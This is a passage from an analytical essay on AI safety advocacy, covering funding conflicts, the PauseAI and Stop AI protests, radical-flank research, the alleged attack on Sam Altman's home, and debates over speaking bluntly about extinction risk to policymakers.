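Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt and to defend. A reader who learns about a donor from the advocate has less reason to suspect concealment. But disclosure can still reduce trust, as it did among Kesselheim's doctors, and it doesn't remove bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. So an AI evaluator who discloses every grant still needs outsiders to check the work.

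Leicht wants many separate organisations, with different politics and different donors, so that a left-wing populist and a right-wing security hawk could each support AI safety without joining the other's coalition. He thinks the occasional fights between these groups would improve their ideas. The argument against this is that a single well-funded organisation can concentrate its money where it has the most effect, and that new organisations take time to earn a reputation in Washington. But variety does address the evidential problem, because agreement between groups with different donors and outlooks is stronger evidence than agreement between groups that share them.

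Funding has begun to diversify. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organisation changed its name partly to reflect its growing number of donors, and that it had more than doubled the money it directed from sources other than Good Ventures. But much of the new money will belong to employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic executives favour Coefficient Giving, though Berger insists that it is "not the Anthropic Foundation". If the field comes to depend less on Moskovitz and more on the staff of one AI company, its conflict of interest will be worse even though it has more donors.

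Advocates could also distance themselves from the AI industry. A reader of Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* urged effective altruists to give up their "all-too-close ties" to it. Some effective altruists also want distance from the warnings. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that people now judge a movement that pays for malaria nets by its loudest minority. Olvera adds that many members, even in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

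Distancing oneself from effective altruism protects credibility only if the separation is real. Amodei says he is not part of the movement, and journalists usually follow the denial with a list of his connections to it. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that he prefers to explain the movement's ideas openly while people are curious (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Real separation is difficult because companies control the models that safety researchers need to study, and a few donors fund most of the independent work. Hinton could leave Google at 75 with an established reputation, but a young researcher who turned down money from both companies and these donors might struggle to find other funding.

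## Do pause campaigns and protests help or hurt moderate advocates?

A volunteer who protests outside OpenAI's offices usually has no grant or government contacts to lose, but her protest may affect people who do. Anton Leicht thinks officials will hold it against the policy analyst who wants a transparency law, while the protesters think the analyst will look more reasonable by comparison and may get more meetings.

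### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its name was inspired by the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause that March, and the institute is now its largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The network wants a temporary halt to frontier AI development, and its members march, petition and meet politicians. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who used to work on animal welfare.

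Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI would not let them break the law. Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out. Stop AI wants the government to close OpenAI and permanently ban artificial general intelligence. In a 2024 press release, the group claimed that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly blocking the entrances to offices and data centres. The organiser who shared the release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) was more cautious, writing that a small group could make trouble for OpenAI and attract public attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. The organiser also stressed that Stop AI was nonviolent and refused to work with activists who had other plans.

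In February 2025, Stop AI members chained OpenAI's front doors shut and sat in front of them. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed (KQED, *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*). A jury later convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing and interfering with a business (San Francisco District Attorney, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*). About 20 members had come to the courthouse with her (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

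PauseAI draws larger but still small crowds. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a London march it helped organise in February 2026 peaked at about 300 people, up from a few dozen at its protest the summer before. Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco* called a march of around 350 people in that city in July 2026 the largest demonstration against AI development in American history. Hundreds marched in London again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Campaigns of this size can't threaten a politician with lost votes, so they depend on attracting attention and convincing officials that many other people agree.

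### Leicht's argument and the organisers' answers

Leicht's first argument against a movement is that useful AI rules depend on details that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies spend on running models instead of training them. Experts can revise their proposals quickly, but people who join a movement commit themselves to a demand and may see any change as a betrayal. A movement that had organised around stopping at GPT-4's level would be stuck with an unworkable demand today. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths, while AI campaigners have no such way to measure a fall in the risk of extinction.

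Elmore and other pause campaigners have argued since 2023 that the public should say what a law has to achieve and leave the wording to legislators. They like "pause" as a message because it is hard to misunderstand and doesn't depend on technical details. It also shifts the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that a new model was safe before building it.

The demands have changed a little, without obvious trouble. In March 2026 Michael Trazzi's campaign, Stop the AI Race, asked company leaders to commit to a pause if everyone else did. By November it was calling for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*. Both demands are versions of one idea, so this was an easy test of whether a campaign can change what it asks for. Leicht's related worry is harder to answer. A politician who hears only that voters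 want AI regulated can satisfy them with a law that does nothing about catastrophe, and a crowd demanding a pause gives him no reason to prefer a strong audit rule to a weak one.

Leicht also expects other causes to capture the movement, because few people will march over a complicated argument about losing control of AI. Organisers will have to recruit people who worry about jobs or the environment, or who just dislike technology companies, and these recruits will eventually decide what the movement wants. The organisers see the same risk. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a 2026 discussion, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He says the group tries to steer conversations with politicians back to extinction.

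Someone else in that discussion passed on a harsher version of the objection, that inexperienced campaigners may build up strong public will and then lose control of it to more skilled political actors. For example, AI companies could set up a sham safety body that blocked everyone else's research and exempted their own, much as American railway companies arguably turned their regulator against competitors. PauseAI's organisers answered that a precise demand, trained chapter leaders and a nonpartisan stance would make this difficult. They said that when a volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines for AI, a colleague who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing. This is encouraging, but a movement that can bring out 350 people has not yet given anyone much reason to capture it.

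Research on messaging gives Leicht some support here. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. Human extinction was the least mobilising harm, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which uses survey data from five countries, recommends that campaigners talk about everyday harms such as lost jobs. A pause campaign that wants to grow therefore has good reason to emphasise the concerns that Leicht thinks will push extinction aside.

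The February march in London brought these concerns together. PauseAI partnered with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. One marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone had mixed feelings about the march, and writes in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) that some other complaints about AI, such as its water use, are dumb.

The best reply to Leicht is that staying away has a downside too. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that Congress will deal with AI anyway and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result. If he is right, the legislation can leave out extinction risk even if no movement pushes it out.

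Leicht's third worry is that organised campaigns will make real public support look fake. He reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money went and dismissing advice they could trace to its main funders. He thinks supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws could not blame its Senate defeat on a donor-funded campaign, because PauseAI had contributed so little to it compared with the populist right.

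Campaigners can point out that polls found majority support for a pause in April 2023, before PauseAI existed, so they can't have manufactured it. This answers the charge of fakery but doesn't fully answer Leicht's point, because an official may not distinguish existing support from organised calls. However, an official may never notice support that nobody organises. At an Australian volunteer's first meeting about AI, a politician's staff said that no constituent had ever raised the subject, although polls there showed widespread concern. Nobody appears to have measured whether officials who learn of PauseAI's funding give less weight to its members' letters.

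Finally, Leicht fears that officials will blame expert groups for whatever protesters do. In the experience of organisers with a background in animal welfare, confrontational activism instead made it easier for groups that seemed reasonable to get meetings. One animal charity attacked Tyson Foods, a large American meat producer, while another praised the company for investing in a start-up that grows meat without slaughter. More radical activists broke into farms at night to film the animals.

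### Do radicals make moderates look reasonable?

A movement's radical wing can increase or decrease support for its moderate wing, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Moderates look better when people compare them with the radicals, but they share the blame for the radicals' actions when people don't distinguish between the two.

The clearest evidence of a positive effect comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Each participant first read about a group whose aims and tactics the experimenters varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Its members either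 marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones and bottles at the cars of oil company employees. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

Participants supported the moderate group more when the first group had used radical tactics. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations, half the smallest effect that the experiment on climate scientists who advocate could reliably have detected. The radical group lost much more support than the moderates gained, falling from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal experiment. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly to the contrast.

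Radical aims did not reliably help the moderates. PauseAI combines a demanding aim with lawful tactics, so on this evidence its call to halt the industry would not make someone who wants an audit law look much better. Stop AI is a more plausible radical flank because it blocks doors, although sitting outside a closed office is much milder than throwing stones.

Surveys around a real campaign gave similar results. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports YouGov surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Social Change Lab, which ran the study. People whose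 awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth most.

The study had no control group, and a United Nations climate summit held at the same time could explain why support rose overall. The summit less easily explains why awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to support for Friends of the Earth but not to support for climate policies. That link is weak, though, and on the Lab's figures would account for only about a third of the small average rise. Respondents had also answered questions about both groups together in the first survey, which may have sharpened the contrast. Simpson worked on both this study and the earlier experiments, so they are not fully independent.

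A larger experiment in France found no such benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four kinds of protest, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, on a representative sample of 8,001 people. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme protests caused larger drops, and a moderate group did not benefit. The drop in policy support is the most worrying result for advocates, because it would hurt moderates even if people could tell them apart from the radicals.

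Other studies have not found that harm to the cause. Simpson's experiments showed no loss of support for climate policy. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists but not the wider movement. In Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, British participants read real news articles about disruptive protests, and the preliminary results are mostly favourable to the cause. Radicals quite consistently become less popular, while moderates gain slightly or not at all, and it is still disputed whether the cause suffers.

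All of this research concerns the climate or animals. The closest experiments on AI test messages or beliefs. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), for example, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects and gave them petitions to sign. Nobody appears to have shown people an AI protest and then measured their trust in a moderate AI group. Such an experiment would be cheap. Participants could read about a Stop AI blockade, a PauseAI march or neither, and then all rate the same testimony from a policy expert.

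### Can people tell the groups apart?

Leicht accepts that radical activists can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts that this can happen in AI safety. Simpson and colleagues similarly say that the benefit they found could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals are one group. Their participants read about the two groups one after the other, which probably made the difference easier to see.

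Before the motorway protests, 87% of the British people Social Change Lab surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for decades. Few people know any AI safety group that well, and the names PauseAI and PauseAI US are easy to confuse. The two groups have different leaders and approaches, but a critic in the *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* discussion argued that people will credit or blame each for what the other does unless one changes its name. Another critic refuses to fund PauseAI as long as it shares a name with PauseAI US, because he objects to how the latter's leader, Elmore, treats other people in the field.

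Some people also take part in both policy work and protests. Nate Soares of MIRI, which briefs policymakers, spoke at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco, as did Elmore. A coalition that included PauseAI, Stop AI and David Krueger's group, Evitable, organised the July march. An opponent could cite the list of organisers as evidence that a professor, a lobbyist and a group that chains doors belong to one movement.

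Officials and voters probably link moderates to pause campaigners for different reasons. Few voters will ever learn that the Future of Life Institute funds PauseAI, but the officials Leicht describes look for such funding ties. Voters are more likely to notice when moderates and protesters use the same language. If a protester outside OpenAI and a scientist at a hearing both say that AI could cause human extinction, a listener who knows nothing else about them has good reason to group them together. Moderates could separate themselves by talking only about cyberattacks and audits, but those who privately expect extinction would then risk their reputation for honesty.

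Some of the groups have set themselves apart from one another by quarrelling. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that a Stop AI protester once climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic, a murderer. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore accuses effective altruists of staying away from her protests and then dismissing the idea of a pause because the protests were small. Press coverage of these fights makes it harder for readers to think that everyone belongs to one organisation.

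A moderate group can also publicly cut ties with someone. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". According to Transformer, Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. The center acted quickly, but it had hired him itself, so keeping away from protest groups would not have prevented the embarrassment.

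The many separate groups that Leicht prefers might also help here, because nobody would blame AI safety for the mistakes of a group that spoke only for artists or workers. He admitted to Transformer that he has no solution to the wide gap in knowledge between people in the field and everyone else.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In November 2025, two months after Leicht's essay, Stop AI gave its critics a reason to take his last worry seriously. Callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff to shelter in place. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI denounced him and said it had itself warned the authorities and AI companies. By the following April, he was still missing and the group said it had removed both founders.

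Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home and set fire to a gate, but no one was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he had threatened to burn down the building. They also say he carried a document warning of "impending extinction" from AI. In May, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer said he had been having a mental health crisis and had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger.

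He had joined PauseAI's public forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier. He posted 34 messages there as "Butlerian Jihadist", a name taken from a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act." PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one, and that he had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. After the attack, a moderator began to delete his messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI disclosed the deletions voluntarily, though an opponent could have made them look much worse.

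He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says he stopped posting when he was told yes, months before the attack.

Some online commentators called the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house a PauseAI activist. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) described him in its headline as an "AI doomer", a term that also covers many people who have never protested. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made the most serious accusation. She told Goldman that anxious young people can be radicalized by hearing that extinction is imminent, even if nobody tells them to be violent. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky as well as the protest groups. Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker profile might have played a part, but wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI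 is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

If Weiss-Blatt is right, the warning itself is dangerous, whether it comes from protesters or from people who write books and public statements. Her explanation is possible, but millions of people have heard extinction warnings, and one suspect's case can't show how often such warnings lead to violence. Transformer points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence one would expect if such messages reliably made people dangerous.

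PauseAI claims the opposite, that organised protest gives frightened people something peaceful to do and somebody to restrain them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly agrees. He thinks that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. But if the allegations are true, two forums with clear rules against violence did not restrain this man. Nobody knows whether others have calmed down after joining, because such cases are rarely reported.

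Advocates could lose trust over the attack even if they bear no blame for it. Weiss-Blatt connects respected authors and lawful protesters with an alleged arsonist, and Simpson and his colleagues thought that kind of link could turn a positive flank effect into a negative one. Goldman's article instead explained at length how PauseAI and Stop AI differ. Some people outside the field didn't seem to disapprove of the attack, and Instagram users asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. They can't be taken as representative of the public, and many were probably more interested in an attack on a rich executive than in extinction.

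No poll appears to have compared trust in AI safety advocates before and after the attack, so its effect on their credibility is unknown. There is little sign that it stopped the campaigns. The San Francisco march that July was larger than the one in March, and police closed streets for it. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the attack. Turnout is not evidence of whether those members listened to her differently afterwards. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that the court case was still at an early stage on 8 July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing. A trial would put the suspect's forum messages back in the news, and pollsters would have another chance to ask people about the advocates before it began.

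## Does blunt talk of extinction close doors with policymakers?

Unlike most protesters, policy advisers meet with officials and could lose that access. Advisers who expect AI to kill everyone disagree about whether to say so to a minister or a senator. Some think the official would stop taking their calls. Others say that officials take the news better than people predict, and that an adviser who leaves it out isn't giving them useful advice.

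### Why some advisers hold back

A restrained adviser starts with something the official already worries about, such as cyberattacks, and asks for a measure that looks sensible whatever one thinks of superintelligence. After a few years, the official should know to call the adviser when a crisis comes. The CeSIA co-founder who sends officials short notes on their current work takes roughly this approach.

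Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to favour modest requests after an earlier warning went badly. In 2019 he worked at OpenAI when it announced the language model GPT-2. OpenAI warned that people could use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, and at first released only part of it. Critics called this a marketing stunt or a betrayal of academic openness. Five years later, Clark wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and with less effect than he had expected. He thought OpenAI had run too few experiments to justify its warnings. Its comparison of machine-written news with real news helped, but it had done nothing similar for impersonation. He also suspected that holding the model back had provoked others to build and release their own versions.

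The same essay, *GPT2, five years on*, argues that "a little goes a long way" in policy. Clark wanted advocates to push a few ideas that would be good in any future, such as government monitoring of what AI can do. He had come to disagree with proposals for licences and a worldwide shutdown, partly because governments rarely give back powers. He also worried that people who believe they are saving humanity overlook how unpopular their ideas are, and so create opposition to them.

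Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, asks readers to imagine a senior policymaker's morning. She thinks about a land war over coffee and about inflation over breakfast, then reads a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. An earnest young person with a PhD then tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years and kill everyone unless she deals with it now. Clark writes that people with this message often don't recognise "how completely crazy they sound".

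Even a sympathetic policymaker would find it politically difficult to act. Her staff would have to add AI to their existing work, and the experts they consulted would disagree. Export controls would anger a large industry, and people would accuse her of serving the companies if she settled for voluntary commitments. If she passed a law and it worked, she would have averted a disaster most people had never heard of, and the advocate who had lobbied her would return to say the law was only the minimum.

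Much of this is about the listener's workload, so it is a better argument for making smaller requests than for saying less. Clark also has a stake, because Anthropic would have to obey the licensing rules he dislikes. And he doesn't advise anyone to hide their beliefs. Willison reports in *5 Questions for Jack Clark* that Clark later said he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" in 2025 about their views on AI, especially how fast powerful systems were arriving.

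### MIRI's strategy

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy takes the opposite approach. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, though it hopes people will build smarter-than-human AI once they know how to do so safely. Policymakers usually compromise, and MIRI expects compromise to weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until the law no longer works. It thinks policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that the danger would kill their own children, and they can't learn that from an adviser who leaves the danger out.

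MIRI also makes a smaller request, that governments and companies install an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls they would need to halt dangerous development later. So even one of the bluntest organisations in the field asks for less than it wants, though it says openly what the smaller request is for.

With this strategy, MIRI accepts that it may be discounted or "uninvited in the short term", and bets that a reputation for straight talk will survive and prove more useful. MIRI gave no data to support this, and said it was new to policy work and probably making some mistakes.

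MIRI's frankness impressed at least one person who disagreed with its position. Two issues after his GPT-2 essay, Clark congratulated MIRI on stating its position so clearly and said he would try to be as blunt himself, though he gave no sign of having changed his mind about a worldwide shutdown. Bluntness hasn't cut MIRI off from policymakers entirely, either. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* lists MIRI's Malo Bourgon among the witnesses at Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI. But outsiders can't tell how many more invitations MIRI would have received if it had been less blunt.

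### Is it lying to say less than you believe?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused diplomatic advocates of dishonesty. They wrote that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, and that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if progress continued. They claimed that many people in AI safety believed this but had not said so publicly. Their newest example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards or halt when its models reach certain dangerous abilities. Many advocates had endorsed these policies much more loudly than they had called for a halt. Leahy and Alfour complained that, as a result, people kept telling them they held a minority view.

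Some of the criticised advocates replied. Paul Christiano said he had never hidden his views. He often pointed out that slower, better coordinated development would be safer, but he thought it would be costly and politically difficult, and would need clearer evidence of danger. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35%, but thought that good scaling policies could cut it to under 5% if a regulator made them compulsory, partly by stopping development where necessary. Someone who believes this can recommend scaling policies without secretly wanting an immediate halt. Greenblatt still agreed that organisations should state their views clearly, and he called it "sketchy" to withhold true statements in order to gain power.

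Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, objected that people can't have a useful discussion once one of them accuses the other of bad faith. He also asked what connection Leahy and Alfour had to ControlAI, which was then campaigning anonymously against scaling policies while demanding frankness from others. ControlAI had hired a truck to circle Parliament Square with a video of Christiano's estimates of the danger. Its website soon named Miotti as its director and disclosed that he also worked at Conjecture, the AI company that Leahy and Alfour ran.

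Alfour's follow-up essay, *On lies and liars*, defines a lie as communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. The definition includes omission and misdirection, and people can lie by accident. He wants this strict standard because people find it hard to act together when they don't know that others share their fears. Each researcher who speaks openly makes it easier for others to agree.

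The definition is broad, though. An adviser who answers a minister's question about data protection without mentioning extinction may leave him with the wrong idea of what worries her most, but few people would call her a liar. Nearly everyone would call her one if he asked whether she expected AI to kill people and she said no.

### Praise for a blunt book

Soares thinks SB 1047's mild demands made its supporters' warning look suspicious, and he also has evidence that people respond well to plain speech. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest guest suggested that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe people out, and thought this could start in as little as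 three years. Some people have told Soares that such officials probably just say what they think their supporters want to hear.

Most of Soares's evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. People with a slight connection to the two writers, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well. But most of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction did not respond, and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

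Most elected officials declined too. Some praised the book privately, but at the time Soares wrote, no member of Congress who had done so would endorse it publicly. Their praise suggests that MIRI's bluntness had not put them off, but they seem to have expected some harm from agreeing openly, and an advocate who wants a law passed eventually needs them to vote in public.

Soares disclosed most of these gaps himself. Seven people is such a small sample that, even if he had chosen them at random, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Authors usually ask people they hope will say yes rather than choosing at random. Soares tried to keep a table of every request, but it became disorganized, so nobody can work out the overall success rate.

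People can also endorse a book without agreeing with it. A retired general can think that people should read about a danger and still oppose the book's proposed remedy. The praise is decent evidence that serious people can read a blunt case for extinction risk without contempt for its authors. It can't show that a milder book would have done worse, because the same readers weren't sent one to compare.

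### Acting as if the danger were obvious

Soares advises people to treat the danger as an obvious, sensible concern, because listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief. He suggests asking a dismissive person what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't.

One commenter agreed that people should state their concerns plainly but disliked hearing contested beliefs presented as obvious. A listener may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot, has misjudged how many people agree, or is an ideologue. The listener also finds it awkward to say that the claim isn't obvious and ask for reasons. The commenter tries to show which claims are harder to accept, and finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take things from us. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He was objecting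 to advocates who worry so much about whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound unsure whether a problem exists.

He then overstated the agreement himself. He wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the chance of danger was really small, but readers pointed to informed sceptics who put it at around 1% or lower. An official who heard his claim and then met one of those sceptics might trust him less, even though he had not lied.

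Understatement also has risks. Another reader warned that many people automatically dismiss arguments based on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster because they hear them so often. Soares thought advocates had caused this by using that argument when they believed the danger was substantial. If he is right, an adviser who believes the risk is 30% but says "1%" to sound moderate is being both dishonest and less persuasive.

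Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what one thinks the main problem is, not being rude. He would be happy for an adviser to tell a senator what she believes, add that he doesn't have to agree, offer to explain her reasons another time, and work with him meanwhile where their interests overlap. She could then spend the rest of the meeting on a reporting rule. Clark's policymaker, by contrast, hears the most alarming version first and then a demand for immediate action. Her irritation might come from the belief, the delivery or the size of the request, and an adviser can change the delivery and the request without concealing the belief.

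### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has published unusually detailed accounts of talking to legislators about extinction. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings with British parliamentarians, most of whom knew only a little about AI. One in three later supported the campaign's statement publicly, although some MPs and staffers had said when they first saw it that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

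ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings and gained more than 100 supporters by February 2026, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The first ten supporters came slowly, but after 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues and the campaign spread more easily. By 5 May it had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About 48.5% of the politicians who attended a meeting and did not already support the campaign signed afterwards.

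García Martínez trusts signatures more than compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor she has wasted their time. But this statement was fairly easy to sign. Its first sentence says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, which is true whether or not the signer agrees. It then warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, but doesn't mention a ban. García Martínez also begins her briefings with the famous names on the May 2023 statement, because she thinks a campaign group's adviser lacks the authority to make the case alone. ControlAI's early success therefore shows that many legislators will accept blunt language about the danger when it comes with respected names and a moderate request.

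lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, compared with about 94 a year for ControlAI. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in 12 months, but it started with wealthy backers, a sympathetic press and majority public support. Both co-authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclosed that they had let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their figures are good evidence that the word "extinction" doesn't drive most legislators away. But none of the eight campaigns was about AI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of blunt language from that of hard work, a new subject or alarming news.

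A better test would compare two messages about AI. Researchers could assign MPs at random to a briefing that opens with extinction or one that opens with cyberattacks, and end both with the same request. They would record who signed and who agreed to a second meeting six months later, and ask each MP how competent and honest the adviser had seemed. If the blunt briefing persuaded 48.5% of MPs and the softer one 35%, the researchers would need about 200 meetings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ControlAI had held just over 160 in total. The invitations would also have to differ, or the trial would miss any MPs who declined to meet because of the word "extinction".

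In government records, lgonza counted about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and none at the department responsible for AI. The AI industry and its supporters had at least 530 across government, so the people most able to change policy were mostly hearing from others. The gap doesn't show that ministers turned ControlAI away, because the group chooses to concentrate on backbenchers and has also briefed the prime minister's office.

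ControlAI now asks for much more. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to stop the development of superintelligence, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. That is somewhat fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, but the two lists may contain different people, so the difference is only a rough sign of how much support a bigger demand loses.

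### The Center for AI Policy

From 2023 until it closed in 2025, the Center for AI Policy spoke frankly in Washington about catastrophic risk. It promoted a licensing system for powerful AI, with independent audits and emergency powers, and drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers and cybersecurity. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years. In three cases, offices accepted its changes to their draft legislation.

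The center closed because it ran out of money, not because Congress stopped meeting with it. People disagree about why donors stopped giving. A former employee admits that the center hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise, and lost two founding members after disagreements about its direction. But the same employee also thinks donors demand too much of advocates. Donors worry that bad advocacy could make AI a partisan issue or entrench a flawed law, whereas bad research usually just wastes money. Some also fear that a meeting with one group takes time that an official would have given to a better one. In one small counterexample, Representative Bill Foster came to the center's demonstration of AI risks and has since attended other AI safety events.

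Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio was backwards. His former colleague thinks it is closer to five to one. García Martínez agrees that the field badly needs more advocates, though she emphasizes the ratio less. Legislators have small staffs and little time to look for technical papers, so somebody has to bring the findings to them. Green-Lowe met people in at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers.

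Clark's account of GPT-2 supports the researchers, because OpenAI's warnings would have been easier to believe with more experiments behind them. Counting people can't settle whether research or advocacy is scarcer. If officials have never heard of a well-established danger, another paper on it will do little, but an advocate who can't answer an official's first technical question may leave the official more doubtful.

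### Who speaks bluntly and who negotiates

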